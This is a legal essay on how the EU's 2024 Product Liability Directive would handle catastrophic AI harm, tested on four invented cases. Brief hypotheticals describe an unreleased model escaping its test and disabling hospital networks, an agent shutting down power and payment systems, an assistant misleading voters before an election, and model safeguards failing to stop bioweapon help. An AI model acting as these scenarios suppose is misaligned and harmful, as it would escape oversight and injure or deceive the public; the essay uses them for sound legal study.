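# Limits of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive for catastrophic AI harm

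## What the directive does, and four cases to test it on

Product liability law settles who pays when a product injures someone or damages their belongings. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union set the EU's rules in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), formally Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 directive and extends the same kind of liability to software, including AI systems. Its preamble gives mostly household examples, such as an exploding glass bottle, a smart fridge, and a television with a faulty video application. People fear much larger harms from the most capable AI models, including mass deaths, the failure of services that whole countries rely on, and damage spread so thinly over a population that no one person can identify their share of it. How far the directive could deal with such harms depends on exactly what a claimant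 has to show.

### Liability without fault

Most claims for compensation depend on somebody's conduct. In such a claim, a person scalded by a kettle would have to show that the maker was careless, for example by skipping a test or ignoring complaints. This is hard to prove from outside the factory, and sometimes the maker was not careless, because even a well-run production line occasionally produces a cracked kettle. Under no-fault liability, also called strict liability, the claimant only has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, however careful the maker was. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains this rule for software businesses about to come under it.

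The justification is in Recital 2 of the 2024 Directive. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create rights on their own. Modern production carries risks that care does not remove, and the lawmakers thought it fairer to put the cost on the businesses involved than on the person who is injured.

No-fault liability still leaves a good deal for the two sides to fight over. A kitchen knife that cuts a finger is as sharp as everyone expects it to be, and its maker owes nothing. A claim succeeds only if all of the following hold:

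1. **A product within scope.** The thing that did the harm is a "product" as Article 4 defines the word, and its first supply or first commercial use in the EU came on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 Directive.
2. **A defect.** The product lacked the safety that the public at large has a right to expect, or that the law requires (Article 7).
3. **A recognised kind of damage.** Article 6 contains a closed list: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use.
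4. **A causal link** between the defect and the damage.
5. **A liable operator.** Article 8 begins with the manufacturer. Where the manufacturer sits outside the EU, the claimant can also pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the EU has neither, the claimant can turn to the firm that handled warehousing and dispatch.
6. **No exemption.** Article 11 lists the defences, among them that the company never put the product on the market and that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.
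7. **A claim in time.** The claimant has three years from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right also ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years where an injury was slow to emerge.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, with some help from court-ordered disclosure and legal presumptions. The company must prove any exemption it relies on. Strong evidence on one element does not make up for weak evidence on another. For example, ten thousand deaths would clearly establish damage but would not help the claimant prove that the product was defective.

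### Software as a product

The 1985 Directive left doubt about what counted as a product, and lawmakers gave that doubt as one reason for replacing it. Article 4 of the 2024 Directive explicitly includes software in the definition. Recital 13 lists operating systems, applications and AI systems as examples, and treats software as a product whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. This matters a great deal for AI because people who use a large model seldom have a copy of it. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, which looks much more like buying a service than buying a thing, and the directive does not cover services as such.

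Whoever develops or produces software is its manufacturer. Recital 13 expressly includes providers of AI systems, as defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The AI Act distinguishes an AI *system* from a general-purpose AI *model*, which can perform many different tasks but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that sells other firms access to a bare model may therefore not be a system provider. This probably changes little, because the developer has still developed software. If another firm builds the model into its own product, the model becomes a component, and an injured person can claim against both companies for a defect in the model.

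One of the directive's exclusions covers free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's free code into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for damage caused by defects in that code.

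The other exclusion is information. E-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" are not products. The Court of Justice of the EU had reached a similar result under the 1985 Directive in the *Krone* case (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

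A chatbot's dangerous answer looks a lot like that newspaper column, but the chatbot that composed it is plainly software. A defendant would argue that the words did the damage and that words are information, while a claimant would argue that the fault lay in a system that generates such words. The claimant's argument seems stronger. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and executing a language model consists of composing an answer. On the defendant's reading, the provider of an AI system that mainly produces text would count as a manufacturer but be liable for almost nothing. Still, the wording does not settle the point, which will come up wherever a model does harm through what people read.

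### Control after release

Unlike a kettle maker, a software company can usually still change its product after selling it. The 2024 Directive calls this "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, the term covers a manufacturer adding a component, supplying an update or modifying the product, as well as authorising or consenting to someone else doing so. It also covers the mere ability to supply updates or upgrades, directly or through a third party. Under Recital 19, that ability is enough to keep a released product within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection with other companies' software simply by making it possible, even if it recommended certain brands.

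Control is easiest to establish when a company runs a model on its own servers, because it can replace the model overnight for every user. If customers download the model instead, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Even then, the definition's reference to an ability to *supply* updates suggests that the company's control continues. Recital 51 supports this reading by making an exception, which relieves the manufacturer of liability where the supply or installation of a security update is beyond its control, for instance because the owner never installed it.

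A manufacturer's control over a product after release affects its liability in two ways. Ordinarily, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after release, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Also, when a court asks how safe the product should have been, it can consider the moment when the manufacturer gave up control, which for a hosted model may be years after launch.

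Under the directive, an AI agent remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the developer can supply updates to it, even if the agent ignores the developer's instructions and is out of control in the everyday sense.

### Through 27 national laws

The 2024 Directive binds the Member States, and each must transpose it, or turn it into national law, by 9 December 2026. A victim in Lyon will therefore sue under French law and a victim in Munich under German law, but Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or laxer than the Directive's own unless the Directive provides otherwise.

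By late November 2026, at least five states had adopted laws implementing the directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Latvia's parliament passed its law on 29 October, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Sweden was set to miss the deadline, because the bill described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027. At the start of November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed France and Spain among the states that had reported no significant progress.

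Late transposition leaves victims worse off. Since *Faccini Dori* (1994), the Court of Justice has held that a person cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the state may owe compensation for the delay, but neither is as good for victims as a statute. The directive's original text covered products released "after" 9 December, but Reed Smith reports that a corrigendum moved the start one day earlier, so a model launched on the 9th falls under the new rules. The German act has the same cutoff.

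### Risks to society and damage to persons

The AI Act is the law that addresses large-scale AI harm. Article 3 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, including to products that companies build on the model. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

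All of this can happen without a victim, because the developer's duties begin before anything has gone wrong and it owes them to the public through a regulator. Article 1 of the 2024 Directive, by contrast, concerns "damage suffered by natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or states. Nothing happens under the Directive until one of them has been hurt and seeks compensation. It does not use the term "systemic risk".

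The two laws also define harm differently. The AI Act's definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Recital 24 of the 2024 Directive excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they come with recognised damage, and it treats pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property or data) the same way. The exclusion is deliberate. Compensating injured people and overseeing a technology are different jobs, and a law can do the first well without attempting the second. But the EU has no liability law written for overseeing a technology. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

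### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented and use round numbers for convenience. Each describes the sort of event the AI Act's definition is meant to cover. In PATHOGEN, OUTAGE and MANIPULATION, a company supplies the software commercially in EU states that have transposed the new rules, after those rules have begun to apply. The 2024 Directive covers software supplied in the course of business even if users don't pay for it.

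In the pathogen case, a criminal buys access to a general-purpose AI model. The developer has trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons and added filters to stop such conversations, but these safeguards fail. The criminal uses the model's help to make and release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people in the EU. The directive recognises death as damage, so the families can easily establish that part of their claim. They will have trouble showing that the safeguards' failure to stop one determined person makes the model defective, and that the model, as well as the criminal, caused the deaths. If they prove both, they still have to collect compensation for all those deaths from a single company.

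In the OUTAGE case, a company sells an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The agent disables the systems of electricity and payment companies in three Member States, and service is out for four days. Shops close, frozen food thaws, and wages arrive late or not at all. Nearly everyone in the three countries is worse off, but much of the loss falls on businesses or on people who have lost only income. The case mainly tests which losses the directive covers.

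In INTERNAL MODEL, a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes from the test and disables hospital networks in the EU, and 30 patients die. The damage is as clear as in PATHOGEN, and there is no criminal to share the blame. But the developer has no customers for this model, and a manufacturer is exempt from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

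MANIPULATION. Before an election, a widely used assistant gives millions of voters misleading answers about the candidates and the issues. Some change their vote and others stay at home. This may be the gravest of the four cases for the country concerned, but no voter has a diagnosable injury, damaged property or lost data, so none has suffered any of the harms listed in Article 6.

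## Which losses can be recovered

Article 6 of the 2024 Directive limits recovery to a closed list of losses. A claimant cannot recover any other loss under the Directive, however large the loss or serious the defect.

### Injury, property and data

Article 6 covers death, bodily injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under Recital 21, a doctor must have certified the psychological condition, which must affect the victim's general state of health and be one that could require therapy or treatment. The recital refers to the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diagnoses, for guidance. Someone trapped in a lift during a blackout has no claim for fear and anger alone, but if they are later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, that harm falls within Article 6.

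The directive covers damage to any property, with three exceptions. The first is the defective product itself. If a boiler with faulty control software sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can claim for the kitchen under the directive but has to rely on the sales contract for the boiler. The second is a product damaged by a defective component that the product's manufacturer built in. The owner of a laptop ruined by a built-in AI assistant therefore can't claim for the laptop under the directive, but could if they had installed another company's assistant without the laptop maker's involvement.

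The remaining exception is property used exclusively for professional purposes. The 1985 Directive excluded much more, covering only property of a type ordinarily meant for private use, and only if the victim mainly used it privately. Under the 2024 Directive, some private use is enough, so a plumber can claim for damage to a van used mostly for work but sometimes for family trips.

The 1985 Directive also had a €500 threshold for property damage, which the 2024 Directive drops. The change hardly matters for a single house fire, but it can matter a great deal when one event causes many small losses. If a power cut spoils €50 of food in each of six million homes, the total loss is €300 million, but no household could have claimed for it under the old threshold.

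The Directive adds destroyed or corrupted data as a new category of recoverable loss, and a claim can include the cost of recovering or restoring files. Under Recital 20, there may be no material loss if the victim has a backup, can download the file again, or gets it back from the company for free. Leaks fall outside this category because the files still exist, and claims over leaked personal data stay under data protection law.

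The professional-use rule is also stricter for data than for property. Under Recital 22, data used for professional purposes, "even if not exclusively so", falls outside the directive because of the risk of litigation "in an excessive number of cases". The plumber can therefore claim for the van but perhaps not for a photo library that mixes pictures of boilers with pictures of the children. A court might separate the photos file by file, which would be sensible, but the text doesn't settle whether it should.

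How much of this victims can recover depends on national law. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reproduced all three categories, and according to A&O Shearman parliament later changed only the section on disclosing evidence. Kowalski reviewed the French draft for the Paris Bar in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026) and found that it did not explicitly mention medically recognised psychological harm or the loss of private data. He warned that these omissions could leave some victims without compensation, particularly for lost data. He also worried that the French notion of psychological harm, whose scope French courts disagree about, may be broader than the directive's.

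### Losses that follow from the damage

A claimant must first show damage from the list. Article 6(2) then covers "all material losses" that result from it, even purely financial ones. Recital 20 gives medical bills, funeral costs and lost income as examples.

Suppose two self-employed couriers each lose four days' earnings during OUTAGE. When the power returns, a surge burns out the electronics of the first courier's van, which her family also uses. The second courier's van is undamaged, but the warehouses he collects from are shut. The first courier can claim for the repair and, on the wording of Article 6(2), for the earnings she lost while the van was off the road. The second can claim nothing, because his loss is purely economic.

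Victims can recover non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, only as far as national law allows. National law also sets the rules for calculating compensation, so a cross-border event can produce different awards for the same injury. For lost data, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the German bill as covering only economic loss, such as the cost of restoring files or buying music and films again. On that reading, a family that permanently loses its only pictures of a dead parent may receive very little.

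Relatives are in a similar position. Under Recital 27, indirect victims (people who suffer because of what happened to the direct victim) should have a right to compensation where national law provides for it. The German bill applies sections 842 to 846 of the Civil Code, which cover, among other things, funeral costs and the support that a dead person owed to dependants. A mother who develops severe depression after her child's death might try to claim as a direct victim, since her own health is damaged, but whether she can is likely to vary by country.

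These rules fully cover the deaths in PATHOGEN, the survivors' hospital bills and, where national law provides for it, the support that children lose when a parent dies. A restaurant owner whom a quarantine order puts out of business has a much weaker claim, because the closure is neither an injury nor damage to property.

### What the list leaves out, and why

Companies, charities, hospitals and governments have no claim for their own losses, because Article 5 protects only natural persons. This holds even for things that people use privately. An employee may drive a company car every weekend, but the car belongs to the company, and Recital 25 speaks of property that a natural person owns. (An insurer or other body can sometimes take over an injured person's claim, which is a different matter from claiming for a loss of its own.)

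Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination only "by themselves", so a natural person may still have a claim if one of them causes damage that the directive covers. If software exposes a man's psychiatric records and he develops a diagnosed depressive disorder as a result, the exposure alone gives him no claim under the directive, but the disorder is damage within Article 6. He could claim the cost of treatment and the income he lost through illness. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system cannot recover anything under the directive for the rejection or the lost salary.

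The Directive excludes some losses partly because the European Parliament and Council wanted to protect human beings. Recitals 22 and 25 justify the exclusion of professional property on that ground. The legislators gave the fear of excessive litigation as a reason only for excluding professional data. Recital 24 gives no reason for excluding pure economic loss.

Lawyers usually defend that exclusion by pointing to how far financial losses spread. A fire damages only what it reaches, but financial losses pass from one business to the next. If a bakery loses power, it can't supply a café, the café sends its staff home, and the staff spend less at the shop next door. They have all lost money because of the same event, and it is hard to find a principled limit on who should be compensated. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo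 warned against liability of indeterminate amount to an indeterminate class of people, and courts have repeated the warning ever since.

There is also an economic argument, which is that some of the losses are not losses to society as a whole. A customer who cannot buy shoes on Tuesday because a shop's tills are down may buy them on Saturday or from a competitor. The shop may lose a sale, but adding up every shop's lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. Businesses can also bargain over who carries the risk of failure and insure against it, whereas a person run over by a delivery robot had no chance to do either.

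The exclusion matters more because the directive sets few other limits on how much a manufacturer can owe. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, and Recital 56 rules out national ceilings. Germany's reform removes its €85 million cap on liability for personal injury, as Reed Smith notes. If a software company also had to compensate every business that lost a day's trade under the same rules, a single bad update could leave it owing many times its own value.

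### The outage in figures

Suppose OUTAGE costs €10 billion in total. The figures below are invented, and each loss appears in only one row. The amounts for property damage and injury include any resulting financial losses.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it | Within the directive's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business interruption, including lost wages and spoilt stock | €9bn | Companies, sole traders, employees | No |
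| Public emergency costs | €600m | National and local government | No |
| Household property | €300m | Private individuals | Yes |
| Death and injury | €100m | Victims and their relatives | Yes |

So at most €400 million of the €10 billion, or 4%, falls within the directive. The real figure would be lower, because some of the household property will be equipment that its owner used only for work, and national law may not compensate every relative or every kind of suffering.

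The electricity and payment companies, whose systems the agent disabled, cannot recover anything for their own wiped servers under the directive because they are not natural persons. Their claims would also fail because the machines are professional property and the files are professional data. The people with claims are the companies' customers, such as a patient whose breathing machine stopped or a household whose frozen food spoiled.

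Oddly, government spending on an emergency can reduce what the manufacturer owes under the directive. If the government spends €50 million on generators for hospitals and care homes, it might save several hundred people whose families would otherwise have had claims against the manufacturer. Those claims never arise, and the directive gives the government no way to recover the €50 million.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of how businesses bear this kind of loss. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage grounded planes, shut businesses and stopped markets, as Gorelick (2024) reported for Bloomberg. The most widely quoted estimate of the cost is in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance business Parametrix. It covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft,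 and finds that the outage affected a quarter of them.

The losses were uneven across sectors. Healthcare companies lost about $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. Together, these two sectors had 57% of the losses but only a fifth of the revenue. The six airlines on the list lost around $860 million, an average of $143 million each. Manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost $36 million in total. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, Parametrix counted lost revenue and increased expenses.

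If the same thing happened to European companies after the directive begins to apply, it would cover none of the $5.4 billion. The claimants would be companies and the losses would be purely financial, and either fact alone would defeat the claim.

The outage may still have harmed people the directive protects. Parametrix counted healthcare companies' losses, not harm to patients whose condition worsened because a hospital postponed an operation. Such a patient would have a personal injury, unlike a stranded passenger who paid for a hotel. Because the estimate leaves out households, small firms and public bodies, it can't be used to confirm or refute the 4% in the invented case. It is also an early figure, published five days after the outage by a company that sells insurance against such failures.

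The CrowdStrike outage is more useful as a test of the argument that businesses can insure themselves. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the companies' losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had agreed to bear a large first part of any loss themselves and their policies had low limits compared with what an outage could cost. Another estimate, from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, put losses for the cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. So even some of the world's best-advised companies bore most of the loss themselves. This was partly a choice, since a large company may prefer to save on premiums and absorb an occasional loss, but a small shop that loses four days' takings may never have considered whether to insure against an outage.

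The argument from contracts has a similar weakness. In OUTAGE the shops have contracts with their electricity and payment companies but not with the firm that made the agent. Most have probably never heard of that firm, so they had no chance to negotiate over its failures.

The strongest objection to the exclusion is that it weakens companies' incentive to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for only 4% of the harm its agent can cause under the directive might spend heavily to stop the agent from injuring someone and much less to stop it from shutting down a payment network. Other claims, regulators and the fear of losing customers may supply some of the missing incentive. But the directive was designed for accidents like an exploding bottle, where injury is most of the harm, and injury may be only a small part of the harm from a systemic failure.

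The fear of unlimited claims justifies some limit on liability, but it doesn't show that the limit has to exclude every business. Lawmakers could, for example, have covered only the companies whose systems fail first, or capped interruption losses alone. Such rules would have been more complicated and would still have left hard borderline cases. The 2024 Directive keeps a simpler rule, but most of the cost of an outage can't be recovered under it.

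### Whether national law can add professional property

Member States have some room to change this result. The authority for this is *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (case C-285/08), a 2009 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the 1985 Directive.

The case began when a generator in a Lyon hospital caught fire because its alternator overheated. Dalkia France, the company that maintained the generator, and its insurer paid for the hospital's damage and sued the alternator's manufacturer. The appeal court in Lyon awarded them about €549,000. The directive did not cover the damage because a hospital generator is professional equipment, but French law allowed the claim and required the claimants to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link.

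The manufacturer objected, with some justification, that this was product liability under another name. The court had already held that the 1985 Directive fully harmonised the matters it regulated, and that states could keep other kinds of liability only if these rested on a different basis, such as fault or a seller's guarantee against hidden defects. The French rule rested on the same basis as the directive.

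The court nevertheless allowed it, reasoning that harmonisation binds the states only within the directive's scope. The 1985 definition of damage did not include property intended and used for professional purposes, so the directive did not regulate compensation for damage to it. France was therefore free to apply the same kind of no-fault rule to such damage. The court found nothing in the text to suggest that lawmakers had meant to prevent this.

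Most of this reasoning carries over to the 2024 text. Article 6 again leaves out professional property, and Recital 25 goes further than the old directive by stating that such property "should be excluded from its scope". Recital 8 bans stricter national rules only on matters within the directive's scope. Article 6(3) also allows national rules on compensation under "other liability regimes".

The 2009 ruling may not carry over to the 2024 Directive. The court relied partly on a recital which said that harmonisation could not be total at that stage, and the 2024 Directive contains no such statement. Its new Article 3 forbids stricter rules that would give "consumers and other natural persons" a different level of protection. Article 2(4) preserves national claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, so it does not protect a national rule that copies the defectiveness test.

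The ruling probably still applies to a hospital or a company, because neither is a natural person and Article 3 doesn't obviously concern them. A self-employed baker is a natural person, but the better reading is that her commercial oven is also outside the directive's scope, since Recital 25 bases the exclusion on how the owner uses the property. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the new text, though, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that a national rule compensating her for a burnt-out oven provides the different level of protection that Article 3 forbids.

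Germany has not used this freedom in its product liability statute. Reed Smith instead suggests section 823 of the German Civil Code, the general provision on wrongful damage, as a possible basis for claims over professional property. That provision requires fault, so a business claimant would lose the main advantage of the directive's approach.

Even the French solution would leave most of the losses in OUTAGE unrecoverable. Suppose that €1 billion of the €9 billion in business losses consists of spoilt stock and burnt-out machines. If all three states extended no-fault liability to professional property, the recoverable total would rise from €400 million to €1.4 billion, or 14% of all losses. The other €8 billion in business losses is lost trade and lost wages, which this extension would not cover. The court's reasoning might allow a national no-fault rule for these as well, because Recital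 24 also leaves pure economic loss outside the directive, but that would be a much bigger step than the one France took.

### Votes, jobs and distress

National extensions of that sort would not help the voters in MANIPULATION, who have lost neither property nor money. A person who relied on a false answer when voting has been wronged in some sense, but there is no bill, repair or treatment to claim for. The same is true of a general decline in trust in elections.

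The losing candidate has a more concrete complaint but would still have to rely on other law. A lost parliamentary salary is pure economic loss. If the assistant spread lies about the candidate, the injury is to reputation, and Reed Smith lists violations of personal rights among the harms that the German bill does not compensate.

Workers who lose their wages because the new government closes a shipyard also cannot recover them, since they have not suffered any damage that Article 6 recognises. The same applies to people who dealt with the software directly. *Produkthaftung und KI*, published by Computer Weekly, gives the example of a language model whose bad career tip leaves someone worse off, and treats this as plainly outside product liability.

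People could still bring claims for some effects of the manipulation. If a disputed result leads to riots, a bystander with a broken arm has suffered a personal injury, and the owner of a burnt family car has suffered property damage. Both would have difficulty proving that the assistant's answers led to the rioters' violence.

Diagnosed distress could affect many people at once. Suppose the assistant has ten million users and one in a thousand develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder because of what it told them. Article 6 doesn't limit the number of victims, so all 10,000 would have recognised damage. If therapy cost €3,000 each, they could claim €30 million, plus any income lost through illness and, in some countries, compensation for suffering. The company would face a serious liability, but each patient would have to show that the assistant caused the illness, rather than the other strains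 of an angry election year.

Compensation on this basis would depend on the illness, not on the damage to the election. A manufacturer could owe millions under the directive if its assistant frightened thousands of people without changing any votes, but would owe nothing if the assistant changed the result without making anyone ill. The order of events also matters. A shipyard worker who becomes clinically depressed after losing his job might, if he could prove the whole causal chain, recover the cost of treatment and the earnings he lost because he was too ill to work. The wages he lost when the yard closed would remain a pure economic loss, because he lost them before he became ill.

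## Who can bring the claims after a mass disaster

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), only individual victims acquire the right to compensation, but other people and bodies may also bring claims. Article 5(2) allows claims by anyone who has succeeded to an injured person's right, has taken it over by subrogation, or is acting on behalf of one or more injured people.

Suppose a man in PATHOGEN spends two weeks in intensive care and then dies. If national law allows, his heirs inherit whatever he could have claimed while alive, such as the wages he lost while in hospital. His health insurer paid for the treatment and may take over the claim for that bill. A consumer organisation might sue on behalf of his family and thousands of others.

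Article 5(2) also mentions succession by contract, which seems to let victims transfer their claims to a company that pursues them in bulk, if national law permits such transfers.

These routes matter most when each loss is small. No household in OUTAGE will hire an expert on AI agents to recover €50 for spoiled food. An organisation suing on behalf of all six million households would need the expert evidence only once, for a claim worth €300 million.

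### How a representative action works

*Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, usually called the Representative Actions Directive, sets the procedure for representative actions. Recital 29 of the 2024 Directive leaves these actions untouched, along with any collective procedures that national law provides.

The Representative Actions Directive applies only to infringements of the laws listed in its Annex I, the first of which is the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Article 21 of the 2024 Directive turns references to the old directive into references to the new one, so product liability stays on the list without an amendment.

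The word "infringements" causes a small difficulty, because the 2024 Directive requires compensation for damage caused by defective products but doesn't forbid their sale. A manufacturer could argue that it has infringed nothing until it refuses to pay. But that reading would make the listing almost pointless, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) gives the sale of a defective product as an example of an infringing practice.

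The households in OUTAGE would first need a qualified entity, which is an organisation or public body that a Member State has designated to represent consumers. To sue in another Member State, the entity must be a non-profit with at least 12 months of public work in consumer protection. It must also be independent of businesses with an interest in the case and publish its sources of funding. States can set different criteria for domestic actions and can designate an entity for a single case. An association that victims' families founded after the disaster could therefore qualify to sue in its own country but not abroad.

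The entity files the claim and describes the group, but does not have to identify every household. As the claimant, it runs the case, and group members cannot interfere with its procedural decisions. If the entity has reasonable evidence and shows that the company or a third party holds more evidence, the court can order disclosure.

The court must check early whether the claims are suitable for a single action, and national law sets how similar they must be. The claims in OUTAGE meet this requirement more easily than those in PATHOGEN, because losses of spoiled freezer food are much alike. Deaths and lasting illnesses need individual assessment, and the proof of cause may differ from victim to victim.

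Each Member State decides how people join an action. Under an opt-in system, the action covers only those who sign up, while an opt-out system includes everyone in the group who doesn't decline. If 2% of the six million households signed up, the claim would be worth €6 million. If the action included all of them and 1% opted out, it would be worth €297 million.

People who live outside the country where the court sits must always opt in. If the six million households are spread evenly over three Member States, an opt-out action in one of them would automatically include only two million. Organisations from all three can sue together in one court, or each can sue in its own country. The Representative Actions Directive leaves other EU rules to determine which country's courts can hear the case and which law they apply.

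The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so an organisation needs funding before it sues a large AI company. Members of the group don't pay those costs unless they caused some of them by their own misconduct, though national law may let the organisation charge them a modest entry fee. Outside investors can fund the action where national law allows, but they must not unduly influence decisions such as whether to settle. They also can't fund a case against a competitor, so a rival AI developer could not fund the action against the developer in PATHOGEN. If a court finds a conflict of interest, it can make the organisation refuse the money or, if necessary, deny its right to bring the case.

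The two sides can settle if the court approves. If the organisation wins in court, consumers are entitled to their share without suing separately, although they may have to come forward to collect it. The European Union ruled out punitive damages under this procedure in Recital 42, so the company pays only for the harm.

Experience with collective actions in Europe has been mixed. *Collective Redress in Europe* (Fairgrieve and Salim, 2022) reported that claimants in France had started only 30 class actions between 2014 and October 2021. Three settled, courts dismissed six at first instance, and no company had been found liable. These figures cover many kinds of claim and predate the new EU rules, which apply to actions brought since 25 June 2023. In Germany, a consumer federation's settlement with Volkswagen over the diesel scandal led to an ombudsman's office that helped to pay car owners.

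The Netherlands has gone further with a 2020 law on collective damages that doesn't restrict the subject matter of claims. In February 2024, an Amsterdam court certified what Moore and Parmar's *Going Dutch on product liability law?* calls the first opt-out product liability group action in Europe. Certification lets a case go ahead as a group action but doesn't decide whether the product was defective. If opt-out product liability actions are that new, the families in PATHOGEN would have few precedents to follow.

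### Bystanders and people injured at work

The 2024 Directive protects any natural person, but the Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers. It defines a consumer as a natural person acting "for purposes which are outside that person's trade, business, craft or profession". Recital 14 confirms that other victims fall outside the procedure, even when the same infringement harmed them.

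A passenger infected on a train in PATHOGEN has never bought anything from the developer and may not know it exists, so the developer could argue that the passenger is a bystander, not a consumer. The passenger has the better argument, at least on a private journey, because the definition of "consumer" depends on the purpose for which someone was acting and doesn't mention a purchase. Recital 14 also covers people whom other laws call "data subjects", and a company can hold data about someone who has never been its customer. Still, the word "acts" fits a shopper better than someone who was infected while sitting on a train, and the text doesn't settle the point.

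People injured at work are in a weaker position. A self-employed courier who catches the disease while delivering parcels was acting for his trade, so he falls outside the definition. A nurse infected on a hospital ward was doing her job, which looks like acting within her profession. Her lawyers could argue that she was serving her employer's purposes and had no business of her own, but a court might not accept that.

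This could divide the victims of a single event. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people who died in PATHOGEN caught the disease at work, their families would have the same rights under the 2024 Directive as everyone else, but might have to sue separately. Article 5(2) of the 2024 Directive doesn't limit representation to consumers, and Member States may extend their procedures to victims whom the Representative Actions Directive leaves out, so whether the nurse's family could join the main action would depend on the country.

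### Insurers and social security funds

Subrogation moves a claim from the victim to whoever has already paid for the loss. If a health insurer spends €20,000 on treating a patient in PATHOGEN, the patient's claim for those costs can pass to the insurer, which then sues the developer. The patient keeps the claim for losses that nobody has covered. The insurer's claim is no better than the patient's was, and the insurer must prove the same things.

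The 2024 Directive accepts claims that have passed in this way but doesn't transfer them. The transfer depends on other Union law, national law or a contract such as an insurance policy. In Germany, for example, section 116 of Book X of the Social Code passes an injured person's claim to the social insurance fund to the extent of the benefits the fund has to provide. Recital 11 keeps health systems, social security and insurance schemes outside the Directive's scope, so they can pay victims without waiting for a court to find the product defective.

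Health insurers' claims could be large. Suppose insurers spend an average of €15,000 on each of the 10,000 people who die in PATHOGEN and €20,000 on each of 30,000 survivors, for a total of €750 million. If 40 insurers divide this equally, each has a claim of almost €19 million and a good reason to pursue it. They would probably be better organised than the families, and might be the first to obtain evidence about how the safeguards failed. They would also compete with the families for the same company's money.

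Emergency spending is different because it usually isn't the cost of any one person's injury. In PATHOGEN, governments would pay for laboratories, vaccines, border checks and quarantine centres. A healthy person who receives a vaccine has suffered no damage under Article 6, so has no claim that could pass to the government.

The line between a victim's loss and the state's own emergency costs isn't always obvious. If the army treats an infected woman in a field hospital, the state has paid for an identifiable victim's care, much as an insurer would. Whether it can recover that cost depends on whether national law counts free care as part of her loss and then transfers her claim to the state. Tents set up for another 500 patients who never arrive are only an emergency cost, because no victim was treated in them.

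### Harm to the public

Successors, insurers and representatives can only bring the claim of an injured person. Nobody can sue under the 2024 Directive for harm to society as a whole. The Directive also gives public authorities no power to make a manufacturer prevent an accident or repair the damage afterwards, so a regulator that wants a dangerous model withdrawn needs a power from another law.

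EU law already handles one kind of public loss, environmental damage, differently. Under the Environmental Liability Directive (*Directive 2004/35/EC*), public authorities act against a business that damages protected species and habitats, water or land. If damage is imminent, the business must take preventive measures without delay. The authority can demand information, give instructions, or do the work itself and recover the cost. Environmental organisations and people affected by the damage can ask the authority to act, and can seek a review if it doesn't.

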